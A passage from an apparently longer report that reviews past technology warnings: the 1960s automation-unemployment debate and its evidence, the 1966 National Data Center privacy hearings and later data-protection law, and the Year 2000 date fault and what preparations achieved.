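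## Employment statistics and a national commission: the automation panic of the 1960s

American unemployment stayed high while companies were installing their first computers, and many people blamed the machines. This fear predated computers. In 1930 the British economist John Maynard Keynes popularised the phrase "technological unemployment", though he thought the problem was temporary and expected people a century later to work about fifteen hours a week. In 1949 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers, that automatic factories would cause disastrous unemployment.

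In February 1961, when a recession had left 5.4 million Americans out of work, *Time* ran a story called "The Automation Jobless". According to the economics blog Conversable Economist, the story cited an expert who ranked automation as the country's second most important problem, after peace. That May, in the speech in which he proposed a Moon landing, President John F. Kennedy also asked Congress to pay for retraining several hundred thousand workers whose skills had become obsolete.

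### A memorandum to the president

On 22 March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution sent President Johnson a memorandum arguing that the industrial economy was "no longer viable". The version printed that summer lists 26 signatories. They included the chemist Linus Pauling; the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal; Gerard Piel, the publisher of *Scientific American*; and Michael Harrington, whose book on American poverty had reached the White House. The student radicals Tom Hayden and Todd Gitlin also signed, as did James Boggs, a Black car worker from Detroit.

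Of the three revolutions, the committee worried most about "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The other two were nuclear weapons, which had made war useless for settling disputes, and the worldwide demand for human rights. The committee thought the three were connected, since Black Americans were demanding jobs just as jobs were disappearing.

Its economic argument began with the fact that most Americans could buy things only because they or a relative had a job. Cybernated factories would produce almost unlimited goods with less and less labour. The people they displaced would have little to spend, so producers would sell less and lay off still more workers. People would remain poor while machinery sat idle, because the country had no adequate way to distribute purchasing power except through wages.

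The committee supported this with recent figures. Output per hour had grown by more than 3.5 percent a year from 1961 to 1963. Unemployment had been at least 5.5 percent since the decade began, and was about 30 percent among Black teenagers. Private industry had created "through its own efforts" only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs added from 1957 to 1962. The committee also argued that the official count of 4 million unemployed should be over 8 million, because it left out people who had given up looking for work.

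The committee's main remedy was a guaranteed income to replace unemployment insurance and relief. The government would provide every person and family with "an adequate income as a matter of right", whether or not they worked. The committee did not say how much would be adequate. For the transition, it wanted 100,000 more teachers trained each year, up to a million low-cost homes a year, at least $2 billion a year of public works, and higher taxes on excess profits. It also wanted public planning agencies, and it wanted the government to use its licensing powers to regulate the speed of cybernation.

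Boggs and the economist Robert Theobald signed the memorandum with a reservation about public works. They thought that if machines were going to take any new conventional jobs, public works belonged to an economy that was disappearing. The memorandum's proposal to create hundreds of thousands of jobs was in tension with its argument that the country should stop relying on jobs.

### Too few skills or too little spending

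Economists had been arguing since the late 1950s about why unemployment stayed high after each recession. Some thought it was structural, meaning that unemployed people lacked the skills employers needed or lived too far from the jobs. Charles Killingsworth, a labour economist at Michigan State University, told a Senate subcommittee in 1963 that automation had shifted demand from poorly educated workers to educated ones. Others, including Kennedy's economic advisers and Robert Solow, thought that consumers, businesses and the government were spending too little.

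The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), set out the arithmetic behind the second view. If workers produce more per hour, employers need fewer of them for the same output. A growing labour force needs additional jobs as well, while a shorter working year spreads the work among more people. To keep unemployment steady, therefore:

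required growth in output = growth in output per hour + growth in the labour force − decline in hours per worker

The commission expected output per hour to grow by 2.8 percent a year in the late 1960s and the labour force by 1.9 percent, while working hours fell by 0.3 or 0.4 percent. Output would therefore have to grow by about 4.3 percent a year to keep unemployment from rising. Between 1953 and 1960 it had grown by 2.4 percent a year. The commission calculated that, given the productivity growth of those years, another 0.4 percentage points a year would have kept unemployment from rising.

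A structuralist could accept this arithmetic, because it does not show whether extra spending would raise output. If employers ran out of suitable workers, they would bid up skilled workers' wages, prices would rise, and the unskilled would stay unemployed. Killingsworth expected that after a tax cut, employers would run short of educated workers before unemployment fell to 4 percent. Those who blamed weak demand expected employers to lower their requirements and hire the people they had been turning away, so unemployment would fall most among the least educated.

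In The New York Review of Books in August 1965, the sociologist Daniel Bell noted that the structural theory appealed to both conservatives and the far left. Conservatives could use it to oppose deficit spending by arguing that retraining would be enough, while Theobald and his allies could argue from it that ordinary economic policy had failed and the whole system had to change.

Some evidence was available before taxes were cut. In 1964 lectures that Bell cited, Solow tested whether unemployment had become more uneven, as it should have if new machines were making particular skills and places obsolete. He found that between 1950 and 1960 regional differences had not widened and the proportions of unemployment among occupations and industries had not changed.

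### What happened when spending rose

Johnson signed a large tax cut in February 1964, a month before the committee wrote to him. Unemployment had peaked at 7.1 percent in May 1961. It was about 5.0 percent in August 1964 and 3.8 percent in February 1966, according to Conversable Economist.

Official sources agree closely on the unemployment rate. Annual averages in *Infra-Annual Labor Statistics*, from the St. Louis Fed's FRED database, are 6.7 percent for 1961, 5.2 percent for 1964 and 3.8 percent for 1966. The National Commission gave 5.1 percent for August 1964 and 4.0 percent at the time it finished its report. Regular revisions to seasonal adjustments can explain a difference of a tenth of a point. The 4.0 percent figure was the latest the commission could have had. The government's *Summary Employment and Unemployment Developments* (1966) gives it for January and notes that it was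 the lowest since early 1957.

The gains among different groups test the structural theory better than the overall rate does. The figures below come from the National Commission, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1966) for teenagers, and Johnson (1965), in *Statement by the President on the Unemployment Rate During October*, for the later nonwhite rate. Official statistics then grouped Black workers with smaller minorities as "nonwhite".

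| Group | Period | Unemployment before | Unemployment after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight years of school or less | 1965 | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| High school graduates, no further education | 1965 | 4.8% | 4.1% |
| College graduates | 1965 | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Teenagers aged 16 to 19 | Summer 1963 to summer 1966 | 18.5% | 13.9% |
| Nonwhite workers | 1964 average to October 1965 | 9.8% | 7.9% |

College graduates already had low unemployment, so the fairest comparison is proportional. Unemployment fell by about 22 percent among the least educated, 15 percent among high school graduates and 7 percent among college graduates. Those who blamed unemployment on weak demand had predicted this pattern.

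It is harder to say how much the tax cut contributed. Johnson claimed success in June, in *Statement by the President on the Decline in Unemployment* (1964), when most workers had been paying less tax from their wages for only about three months. Spending on the Vietnam War later pushed unemployment down further. But the rate had already fallen to about 4.4 percent by July 1965, when Johnson announced the first big increase in troops, so more than half of the fall since the tax cut came before the main build-up.

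The draft also removed young men from the civilian labour market. The armed forces grew by fewer than half a million between mid-1965 and mid-1966, when there were about 76 million civilian workers. Even if every recruit would otherwise have been unemployed, the unemployment rate would have been only about 0.6 percentage points higher. Killingsworth later pointed to the war, federal training programmes and a change in how the government counted their participants. These objections mean the tax cut deserves less credit, but they do not explain why employers hired so many poorly educated workers.

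The committee already had an answer, having argued that military and space spending was hiding a far worse shortage of work and that unemployment would be several times higher without it. The United States later came close to testing this claim, when military spending fell from about 9 percent of national output in 1968 to about 5 percent ten years later. Unemployment in 1979 was 5.8 percent, and civilian employment had grown by more than 20 million since 1968.

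The memorandum's other checkable expectations also failed. The committee expected productivity growth to rise above 3.5 percent a year, but it slowed sharply in the 1970s. The committee doubted that Black unemployment could drop substantially, but the nonwhite rate fell to 6.4 percent by 1969, still about twice the white rate. It also warned that if computers transformed services too, private employers would add no significant number of jobs. Private payrolls grew from about 48.6 million people in 1964, by the National Commission's figures, to about 58 million in 1969.

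### Bell's objections

Bell began his essay with the saying "For example is no proof". He complained that writers on automation described spectacular machines and ignored the economy as a whole. On his reading, the committee had claimed that cybernation was a complete break with earlier machinery, that technology was changing faster and faster, and that high unemployment proved both claims.

He thought the first claim was speculation. The journalist Charles Silberman had reported in *Fortune* that no major American industry had a fully automated process, ten years after computers came into use. The Department of Labor had examined 36 large industries and expected computers to control production in at most 14 of them within a decade. Eight of those 14, including oil refining, already relied heavily on machinery.

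Bell noted that nobody had a direct measure of how fast technology was changing. Output per hour was the best substitute, and its growth had risen from 2 percent a year before 1947 to about 3 percent afterwards. But much of the improvement came from farming, where output per hour grew by 5.7 percent a year as underemployed people left for factory jobs. In manufacturing, where automation was supposed to be happening, it grew by 2.5 percent. The committee had relied on three years of recovery from a recession, when output per hour usually rises quickly because firms can produce more with the staff they already have.

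Bell also cited a survey of 1,325,000 employees in ten federal agencies that used computers heavily. Over three years computers had displaced 1,628 of them, and at most 2 percent of those, about 33 people, had lost their jobs. This evidence is weaker than it looks because counting redundancies misses the clerks an agency would have hired if it had not bought a computer. *Time* had reported that labour experts worried most about jobs that would never be created. Bell conceded that such industries would have fewer new jobs, but thought this was how living standards rose.

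Bell was less persuasive about coal, whose job losses he blamed on competition from oil and gas. He was on the National Commission when he wrote this, and six months later he signed its report, which listed coal miners among the workers who had lost out to new technology.

### The commission's findings

Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress in August 1964 and asked it to look ten years ahead. Its fourteen members included Bell, Solow, Reuther, the civil rights leader Whitney Young, and Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM, who joined after another member died. Watson dissociated himself from any recommendation that involved computers, because his company sold them. The members met for two days a month through 1965, heard witnesses and commissioned studies from outside experts.

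The commission concluded that change had sped up without any sharp break. Output per hour in the private economy grew 2 percent a year from 1909 to 1947 and 3.2 percent a year from 1947 to 1965. Excluding farming, the rate rose only from 2 to 2.5 percent. The commission took these differences seriously. At 2 percent a year, output per hour doubles in 36 years, and at 3 percent it doubles in about 24, or little more than half a working life.

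The commission also looked at how quickly inventions reached the market. Frank Lynn examined 20 major innovations and found that the average time from basic discovery to commercial product had fallen from 37 years for those before 1920 to 14 years for those after 1945. Edwin Mansfield studied 12 innovations in four industries and found only a slight and unclear tendency for later ones to spread faster. The commission acknowledged that these were too few cases to settle the question. It sensibly inferred that most of the major discoveries likely to affect the economy significantly by 1975 were already in commercial development.

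The commission concluded that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". It found that new machines helped determine which workers lost their jobs, but total spending determined how many people were unemployed and for how long. It blamed the high unemployment of the late 1950s on "passive public policy".

The commission's proposals were much bolder than that diagnosis might suggest. It wanted the government to act as employer of last resort, starting with $2 billion for 500,000 jobs in places such as hospitals, schools and parks. It recommended a floor under family incomes and asked Congress to study a negative income tax, under which the Treasury would pay people whose earnings fell below a set level. It also proposed fourteen years of free education, a national computer system to match people with vacancies, and a permanent program to help families who had to move to find work.

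The commission and the Ad Hoc Committee agreed on many policies, but the commission wanted an income floor mainly for people who could not or should not work, and jobs for everyone else. The committee expected the jobs to disappear, so it wanted an income for everyone.

Five commissioners, including Reuther and Young, complained that the report lacked urgency. Two others, both businessmen, thought it undervalued the benefits of technology.

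The commission's own forecasts had mixed results. At its request, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that 88.7 million Americans would be working in 1975, assuming that policy would hold unemployment to 3 percent. The actual figure was fairly close, at about 85.8 million, but unemployment that year averaged 8.5 percent. A severe recession had followed the 1973 oil crisis, and no serious observer blamed computers. The commission had been right to doubt that automation would cause mass unemployment, but it was overconfident about governments' ability to address the other causes.

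### Why the work did not run out

Economists often accuse people who fear automation of the *lump of labour fallacy*, the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do, so any work a machine does is lost to people. Suppose 100 people make 1,000 shirts a week, and a new machine lets 50 people make the same number. If the price falls and customers buy 2,500 shirts, the factory needs 125 workers. If they buy only 1,500, it needs 75, and 25 people must look for other work. But if customers spend less on shirts in total, they have money left for other things, and the firms that sell those things can hire.

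This argument shows that work need not run out, but not that enough new work will appear, or that it will appear soon, nearby and at a decent wage. Customers may save the money instead of spending it, and total spending did grow too slowly in the late 1950s. Machines may also become able to do both the old work and the new, which is why some pessimists compare workers to horses, which engines almost completely replaced.

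The Ad Hoc Committee did not commit the simple version of the fallacy. It wrote at length about the country's need for schools, homes and clean water, but doubted that an economy based on wages could turn those needs into paid demand fast enough. That doubt was reasonable in March 1964, but events over the next two years contradicted it.

In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016), James Bessen traced what had happened by 2010 to the roughly 270 detailed occupations in the 1950 census. Most still existed. Some had disappeared because people stopped wanting the service, as with boarding-house keepers, and a few because another technology had replaced the whole activity, as with telegraph operators. Bessen attributed only one disappearance, that of the lift operator, mainly to automation.

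Bessen's result is striking partly because of how he framed the question. A telegraph operator whose customers bought telephones still lost her work to a machine. An occupation can also survive in the census after most of its workers have gone. According to the National Commission, the number of farmers and farm workers fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964, yet farming would still count as a surviving occupation. The study is good evidence against the idea that machines usually abolish whole occupations, but much weaker evidence of how many people they displace.

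In *New Frontiers* (2024), David Autor and three colleagues studied how new kinds of work appear. They compared successive editions of the Census Bureau's index of the job titles people write on their forms, looking for titles that had been added, such as wind turbine technician. They estimated that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 did kinds of work that had not existed in 1940. So even an excellent forecaster in 1964 could not have named many of the jobs that would replace the ones at risk.

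They also matched the text of patents to job descriptions, to separate inventions that helped workers do more from inventions that did the workers' tasks. The first kind tended to produce new job titles, and the second reduced employment in the occupations it affected. Those losses had grown since 1980 without a matching increase in the gains. New work had also shifted from middle-paid factory and office jobs to well-paid professional jobs and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services. This evidence supports the optimists more strongly for the decades after 1964 than for recent ones.

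### The telephone operators

None of this shows whether the people who lost the old jobs got the new ones. *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), by James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, examines that question using an earlier case. In the 1920s, telephone operating was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switching in more than half of its network, so callers could dial numbers themselves. It converted whole cities at a time, on different dates, which allowed an unusually clean comparison between women in cities that already had dial service and women in cities that didn't yet have it.

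After a city changed over, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent. But the next group of young women there were no less likely to have a job. More of them became typists and secretaries, or worked in restaurants and beauty salons.

The women who were already operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross linked individuals from one census to the next and found that, ten years later, operators in converted cities were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or not working. A local employment rate would not have shown this, because younger women's success offset the older women's losses.

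Bell had used the same industry as an example of painless automation, joking that without the dial system the telephone companies would need every woman in the United States. That may have been a fair comment on the number of calls in 1965, but demand in 1965 did not help a 30-year-old operator whose exchange had closed in 1930.

### Who lost in the 1960s

An average unemployment rate also does not show how many people are unemployed over a year. In 1964 about 3.9 million Americans were out of work at any one time, but the National Commission counted 14.1 million who were unemployed at some point in the year. Between a third and a half of them had lost their jobs permanently or indefinitely.

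Some places lost most of their work at once. Employment in coal mining fell by 46 percent between 1947 and 1954, and many miners lived in Appalachian valleys where there was little other work. In the national employment figures, a new office job in Chicago would offset a lost mining job, even if no miner could take it.

Mechanical cotton pickers and other machines drove many Black workers off Southern farms and into cities, where the semi-skilled factory jobs they could get were becoming scarcer. The commission reported 700,000 fewer production and maintenance jobs in factories than at the end of the Korean War. It also acknowledged that employers turned Black applicants away because of their race. Machines and discrimination reinforce each other when employers can choose among many applicants, because the people employers like least are the first to go without work.

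Detroit's unemployment rate in a good year could be misleading. Bell pointed out in 1965 that demand for cars had brought it below the national average. But the historian Thomas Sugrue found in *The Origins of the Urban Crisis* (1996) that the city had lost 134,000 manufacturing jobs between 1947 and 1963. Companies had automated some of the work and moved much of the rest to suburbs and small towns, where Black families often could not buy homes. The boom lowered unemployment but brought few of those factories back. Boggs, who had watched this happen while working in a car plant, had better grounds for alarm than the national statistics suggested.

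The committee was also right that the unemployment rate leaves out people who stop looking for work. Suppose that, of 100 men, 92 have jobs, 5 are looking for work and 3 are doing neither. The unemployment rate is 5 out of 97, or about 5 percent. If the 5 stop looking, the rate falls to zero, even though none of them has found work.

American men did slowly drop out of the labor force, especially those with less education. About 97 percent of men aged 25 to 54 were working or looking for work in 1964, compared with about 89 percent in 2024. The president's Council of Economic Advisers reported in 2016 that the rate had fallen from 97 percent in 1964 to 83 percent in 2015 among men with no more than a high school education, but only from 98 to 94 percent among college graduates. The council thought weaker demand for less educated men was a large part of the reason. Automation probably contributed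 to that weaker demand, but so did imports, and illness and prison records kept other men out of work.

Among all adults, however, the share in work rose from about 56 percent in 1964 to 64 percent in 2000, because so many women took paid jobs. The committee's theory implied that this share would collapse.

### Early or wrong

Martin Ford, a software entrepreneur, argued in *Rise of the Robots* (2015) that the committee had predicted a jobless economy too early, but that many of the expected signs had since appeared. Ordinary workers' weekly pay, adjusted for prices, was about 13 percent lower in 2013 than in 1973, although productivity had roughly doubled. The American economy had created no net jobs between the end of 1999 and the end of 2009. Ford also proposed a guaranteed income.

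Ford has better evidence on wages than on jobs. The memorandum predicted that the link between work and income would break because people would have no work. The pay figures suggest instead that many people had work but gained little from economic growth, a different problem that workers might not find much easier. The size of the fall in wages also depends on the price index used and on whether health insurance and other benefits are counted.

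The jobless decade is a poor indicator because it began near the peak of a boom and ended just after the worst recession since the 1930s. American employers added more than 15 million jobs in the ten years after Ford's book, and in early 2023 unemployment fell to 3.4 percent, the lowest since 1969.

The evidence of harm from automation is better at the local level. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. They estimated that one extra industrial robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4 percent. The losses were concentrated in manufacturing areas, especially those that made cars.

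The committee was wrong to claim that the economy of 1964 was already running out of jobs. Ford can still argue that its broader warning will come true, since no employment record can rule that out. He argues that the outcome might change because software can now learn tasks that once needed a person's judgement, while the computers of 1964 mostly handled payrolls and similar routine work. The employment figures for AI, discussed later in this report, are more relevant to this argument than anything from the 1960s.

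## Hearings, field surveys and country comparisons: warnings that were acted on

In July 1966, five months after the National Commission rejected the fear of mass unemployment from computers, a House subcommittee examined a proposal by economists for the government to build a computer center for its statistics. The congressmen thought officials could use the center to keep a file on every American. The government dropped the plan, and Congress later passed a privacy law. In the 1990s, governments and companies acted on another warning and spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting the way computers stored dates, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

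A quiet outcome like that could mean that a warning was false or that it worked.

### A data center for economists

*Statistical Dèjá Vu* (Kraus, 2013) traces the plan for a National Data Center to a 1959 meeting of the American Economic Association, whose leaders wanted researchers to have better access to figures the government had already collected. A committee under the Yale economist Richard Ruggles then spent three years studying federal agencies. In April 1965 it reported that 20 agencies held more than 600 major sets of data, on about 30,000 computer tapes and 100 million punched cards. Researchers often could not find out what data existed. The committee proposed a center that would gather the tapes, preserve them and supply results to scholars.

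The Bureau of the Budget, the president's budget office, asked the economist Edgar Dunn to review the idea. Dunn thought the main problem was that agencies organised their files differently, so their records couldn't be matched. He thought common standards would solve much of this without moving any tapes. But he also listed about 9,000 tapes that could form the core of a center, at a cost of about $260,000 (Chartrand, 1968, *The Federal Data Center*). More than half of them came from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. *A Study of the Movement for a National Statistical Data Center (1960-1967)* (Yorsz, 1976) explains that Dunn mainly wanted to save tapes that agencies might erase. Congressmen read the list as the first step toward something much bigger.

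A third group, led by the economist Carl Kaysen, recommended in October 1966 that the center assemble all the government's large collections of economic and social data. Kaysen covered privacy in a two-page appendix, which he wrote after Congress held its hearings.

### The Gallagher hearings

Cornelius Gallagher, a Democrat from New Jersey, led the House hearings from 26 to 28 July 1966. His witnesses included Vance Packard, who had written a popular book about the loss of privacy, and Charles Reich, a law professor at Yale.

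Their central argument was that joining separate records on one person creates a power that none of the records gives alone. Suppose tax records show that a teacher gives money to a radical newspaper, hospital records show that she has been treated for depression, and police records show that she was arrested at a demonstration when she was nineteen. An official who wanted all this information would have to persuade three sets of clerks to release it. If the three files share an identity number and are stored on one computer, he can get it in a minute. He can also list every teacher in the state with an arrest and a history of depression, which none of the three offices could have done alone.

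Yorsz concludes that many people saw bureaucracy as one of the best safeguards of privacy, because scattered files are a nuisance to collect. The witnesses also thought records would become less accurate as they were passed on. A man with two or three speeding tickets might appear in a central file as having a criminal record, with no explanation. Reich worried about the evaluations he wrote for his students. An employer who received one could telephone him to ask what he meant, but ten years later a computer would still supply a harsh remark from it to people who had no reason to question it.

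Some congressmen asked why the center could not remove people's names. Ruggles replied that researchers needed the names, or some other identifier, to match files. An economist who wants to know whether a training course raised people's earnings has to find the same person in the training records and the tax records. His answer was correct, but it strengthened the opponents' case, because they feared the same ability to join records on one person that made the center useful to economists.

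The planners argued that they would release only totals and averages, and that the Census Bureau had kept individual answers secret for decades. Raymond Bowman of the Budget Bureau apologised that the Ruggles and Dunn reports had not discussed privacy, and explained that statisticians took confidentiality for granted. In 1968 a senior Census Bureau official wrote that misuse of census records had never caused a scandal. In 2007, however, Margo Anderson and William Seltzer reported that the Bureau had given the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in Washington in 1943, after a wartime law lifted the guarantee of secrecy. The list was short, but it showed that confidentiality could end when the law changed. Canon Michael Hamilton had raised a similar concern in a sermon at Washington Cathedral in September 1966, when he asked what would happen if a tyrant gained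 control of the files.

### Paul Baran's testimony

Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, had designed communications networks meant to survive a nuclear attack. He gave the subcommittee a list of safeguards, which *The Computer and Invasion of Privacy (1966)* (2020) reproduces. He said operators should encode data on telephone lines and in storage, record who asked for what, and have outsiders check the programs for secret entrances. The computer should also alert a human operator if one person made an unusual number of requests across several files. All of these safeguards are now ordinary practice.

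Representative Frank Horton asked Baran whether Congress could require a foolproof computer that gave out only statistics. Baran called "foolproof" a "rough word". If officials knew every question they would ever ask, they might be able to store only the answers, but otherwise they had to keep the raw records. Even totals can reveal information about individuals. If only one of a town's 20 doctors is a woman, anyone who obtains the total income of all 20 and that of the 19 men can find hers by subtraction. Baran and another computer expert described programs that would detect such sequences of questions, but they thought a clever programmer with enough time could get past any defence. The best a designer could do was make breaking in cost more than the information was worth.

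Baran also told the subcommittee that many large computers, if connected, could threaten privacy just as much as a central facility. In *Remarks on the Question of Privacy* (March 1967), he predicted that organisations would connect their systems to save money, before they had adequate safeguards.

### The end of the plan

Newspapers were almost all hostile to the center. One in New Jersey called it "A Giant Peeping Tom", and the *New York Times* compared it to an Orwellian nightmare. The Budget Bureau retreated and promised that the center would hold only samples and summaries.

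Yorsz dates the end of the plan to March 1967, when Gallagher announced that the Bureau would do nothing until it had studied the consequences. Kraus found from the Bureau's papers that officials went on to draft a bill, which nobody introduced, and had stopped work by 1970. Her date is better, since Chartrand still described the question as unresolved in June 1968.

The hearings may not deserve all the credit for stopping the data center. Bowman had never been enthusiastic about it, and the Census Bureau told its advisers in January 1967 that most government records could not yet be matched and that matching the rest would be very costly. A center that opened in 1968 would probably have disappointed the economists, and for some years it would have been of little use to a government that wanted to oppress people.

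### What computers had changed by 1972

While Congress argued about future databanks, a National Academy of Sciences project studied existing ones. In *Databanks in a free society*, Westin and Baker (1973) reported on visits to 55 organisations chosen because they were among the most advanced users of computers, including the Social Security Administration, the Kansas City police, Bank of America, a credit bureau and the Mormon Church. The researchers interviewed managers and computer staff and compared what personal records each organisation collected, who could see them, and whether people could inspect their own, before and after it bought computers. They also sent a questionnaire to a much larger group.

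They found that computers had so far changed little except speed and cost. Most organisations had moved their paper files onto tape and kept their old rules, good or bad. These organisations were not collecting more intimate information than before, and few were sharing more of it with outsiders. Several ambitious plans to combine files had run late or failed because the work was harder than the salesmen had promised.

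Choosing advanced users was sensible, because they were the most likely to be producing dossiers by computer already. But the researchers depended on organisations that agreed to a visit, and a secretive agency had good reason to refuse. In 1970 the former Army captain Christopher Pyle had revealed that the Army was keeping files on civilian protesters. Westin and Baker did not dismiss the fear. They expected cheaper computers to remove the practical obstacles within a few years, and urged Congress to make rules before then.

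The public was more alarmed than these findings warranted. Gellman's *The Social Responsibility of Computer Specialists* cites an American survey in which 53 percent thought computer files might be used to destroy individual freedom and 58 percent expected computers to keep people under surveillance.

### The fair information principles

In 1973 an advisory committee to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare proposed rules for such files. Its report, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, contained five principles that lawmakers around the world later adapted:

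- No organisation should keep a system of personal records whose existence is secret.
- People should be able to find out what is in their records and how an organisation uses them.
- People should be able to stop an organisation from using information for a new purpose without their consent.
- People should be able to correct their records.
- Organisations should make sure that the data are reliable enough for their intended use, and guard against misuse.

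The rule about new purposes most directly addresses the fear that files would be joined. A hospital that gives a patient's records to the police is using them for a purpose the patient never agreed to.

President Gerald Ford signed the Privacy Act on 31 December 1974, a few months after Richard Nixon's resignation. The Act lets people see and correct the records that federal agencies keep on them, and generally forbids an agency to disclose a record without the person's written consent. However, it makes a large exception for any "routine use", which is a use that the agency has announced and considers compatible with the purpose for which it collected the record. The Senate's bill would also have created an independent commission with the power to demand documents, according to *Senate Report No. 93-1183*. The final Act created only a temporary commission to study the subject.

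European governments often went further than the American Act, which covered only federal agencies. The West German state of Hesse passed the first data protection law in 1970, and Sweden passed the first national one in 1973. West Germany followed in 1977 and France in 1978. The French law came after *Le Monde* revealed a plan, called SAFARI, to link government files through each person's national identity number. All three national laws covered companies as well as the state.

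### Joined after all

Federal agencies found that they could combine records without a central data bank. In 1977 the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare compared lists of welfare recipients with the federal payroll to catch employees claiming benefits illegally. Officials treated this as a "routine use" of the records. Many more comparisons followed, and in 1988 Congress required agencies to sign a written agreement for each one and to check the results before cutting off anyone's benefits. Kraus notes that the law also included a provision that it did not authorize a national data bank.

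Security agencies collected data on a larger scale and in secret. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, revealed that the agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. Congress ended that bulk collection two years later.

Meanwhile, companies called data brokers built files from shop purchases, public records and web browsing. The Federal Trade Commission examined nine of them in *Data Brokers* (2014) and found that one held 3,000 categories of information on nearly every American consumer. Intelligence agencies have since acknowledged buying commercial data, so the state may be able to buy information that the law bars it from collecting directly.

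In March 2025 President Donald Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records. A federal judge blocked staff from his Department of Government Efficiency from accessing Social Security files, but in June the Supreme Court allowed them access while the lawsuit continued. The IRS also agreed to give immigration officers the addresses of people they were trying to deport, and in August it handed over about 47,000 of them. In November Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly stopped the sharing, finding that the IRS had probably broken the law on tax secrecy. These decisions were interim, and at the end of 2025 no court had made a final ruling on how far the Privacy Act allows the government to combine its files.

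### Averted for a time, or aimed at the wrong target?

There is a fairly strong case that the databank warning was an averted forecast. The government gave up the center after a public outcry, and for about fifty years it mostly combined records for one stated purpose at a time. Trump's order to remove barriers to combining records is evidence that those barriers were real.

Denmark is the best evidence against this reading. It gave every resident an identity number in 1968, joined its records far more thoroughly than Ruggles had proposed, and in 1981 took a census from them without sending out a questionnaire, yet it remained a free country. So joined files don't by themselves produce a police state, contrary to what some newspapers had implied. But Denmark also passed data protection laws in 1978, and most of the American critics were worried about what a bad government could do with the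 files. Denmark had a run of good governments, so its experience can't test that worry.

Holt argues in *60 Years Ago, Congress Warned Us About the Surveillance State. What Happened?* that Congress was so focused on government surveillance that it left companies free to become the main holders of Americans' personal data. She quotes the historian Margaret O'Mara, who thinks this choice allowed today's technology giants to grow so large. Holt is right about the law, but her claim that companies filled a vacuum left by the center's failure is doubtful, because credit bureaus already kept files on millions of people in the 1960s and a center for economists would not have sold mailing lists or advertising.

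Some people did pay attention to companies at the time. In 1968 Gallagher warned that credit bureaus, hospitals and police departments could link their computers as the early railways had linked their tracks. In *Privacy Aspects of the Cashless and Checkless Society*, Armer (1968) testified to the Senate about electronic payments. The trade newsletter EDP Analyzer (1975) reported that a bill before Congress would extend privacy rules to "all other types of organizations", but Congress did not pass it.

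Packard told the subcommittee that Big Brother might turn out to be "a relentless bureaucrat obsessed with efficiency". If he meant a government official with a central computer, people prevented that for decades, partly because tapes were incompatible, but if he meant that somebody would hold a detailed file on nearly every American, companies he had not named made it come true. Baran's forecast was correct as stated, because separate systems were connected before they were safe, as he had expected.

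### The year 2000 fault

Programmers in the 1950s and 1960s saved space by storing years as two digits, so that 1965 became 65. A punched card had room for only 80 characters, and few people expected their programs to last until the end of the century. To find the age of a woman born in 1935, a program subtracted 35 from the last two digits of the current year. In 1999 this gave 99 − 35 = 64, but in 2000 it would give 0 − 35 = −35. The program might then refuse her a pension, treat her as 35, or stop working. Programs could also reject a bank card that expired in "00", or sort new invoices as the oldest.

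Engineers could reproduce the year 2000 fault, so nobody seriously disputed that it existed. A Michigan greengrocer sued the supplier of its tills in 1997 because they crashed whenever a customer paid with a card that expired in 2000. When Chrysler set the clocks forward at one of its car plants that year, the security system shut down and nobody could get out.

The dispute was about how far the failures would spread. By late 1998 Edward Yardeni, the chief economist at Deutsche Bank's American securities firm, put the chance of a severe global recession at 70 percent. Others expected power cuts, empty shops and riots. They argued that each organisation depended on others, so a bank with perfect software could still fail if the telephone company did. They also feared that date faults were hidden in millions of chips inside lifts, pumps and medical equipment.

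Gartner, a consulting firm, estimated that repairs would cost $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide. The US Commerce Department later put American spending at about $100 billion, including roughly $8.5 billion by the federal government. These totals overstate the cost of the fault, because many organisations used the deadline as a reason to buy computers they would soon have needed anyway.

Some systems did fail. Thousands of British card machines stopped accepting payments on 28 December 1999 because they checked dates four days ahead. For several hours, the Pentagon could not process pictures from some spy satellites, and the US Naval Observatory's website gave the year as 19100. The most harmful known case was at a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, where a program miscalculated the ages of pregnant women. For almost five months, it gave more than 150 of them the wrong risk of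 having a baby with Down's syndrome, and some who had been told their risk was low gave birth to affected babies.

No recession came in 2000. The American recession that began in March 2001 followed the collapse of technology shares, so Yardeni cannot claim it.

### Countries that did little

The United States, Britain and Australia prepared heavily for Y2K. Italy and Russia started late and spent much less, and the US State Department was worried enough to let many of its staff leave Russia over the new year. Yet Italy and Russia had no more serious trouble than the countries that had spent heavily. In *The Y2K Scare* (2005), the economist John Quiggin argued that much of the effort was unnecessary, citing this result and the fact that small businesses that had done nothing also fared well.

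The comparison is only suggestive, because the countries differed in other ways that affected their risk. Russian factories and offices relied less on computers, and their staff were used to working by hand when equipment failed. Countries that started late could also use repairs made elsewhere. Once an American company had corrected its software, Italian customers could install the correction for little or nothing, so Italy's low spending does not mean that its systems went unrepaired. Governments that had done little also had less reason to look for small failures or announce them.

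Comparisons within a country avoid some of these problems. By September 1999 only 28 percent of American schools had finished preparing their most important systems, and few reported serious trouble in January 2000. This supports Quiggin, but only for schools and similar organisations. A school with a faulty payroll program could write cheques by hand for a week while someone repaired the program. A large bank ran millions of lines of old custom code, and could not have waited for each fault to appear before fixing it.

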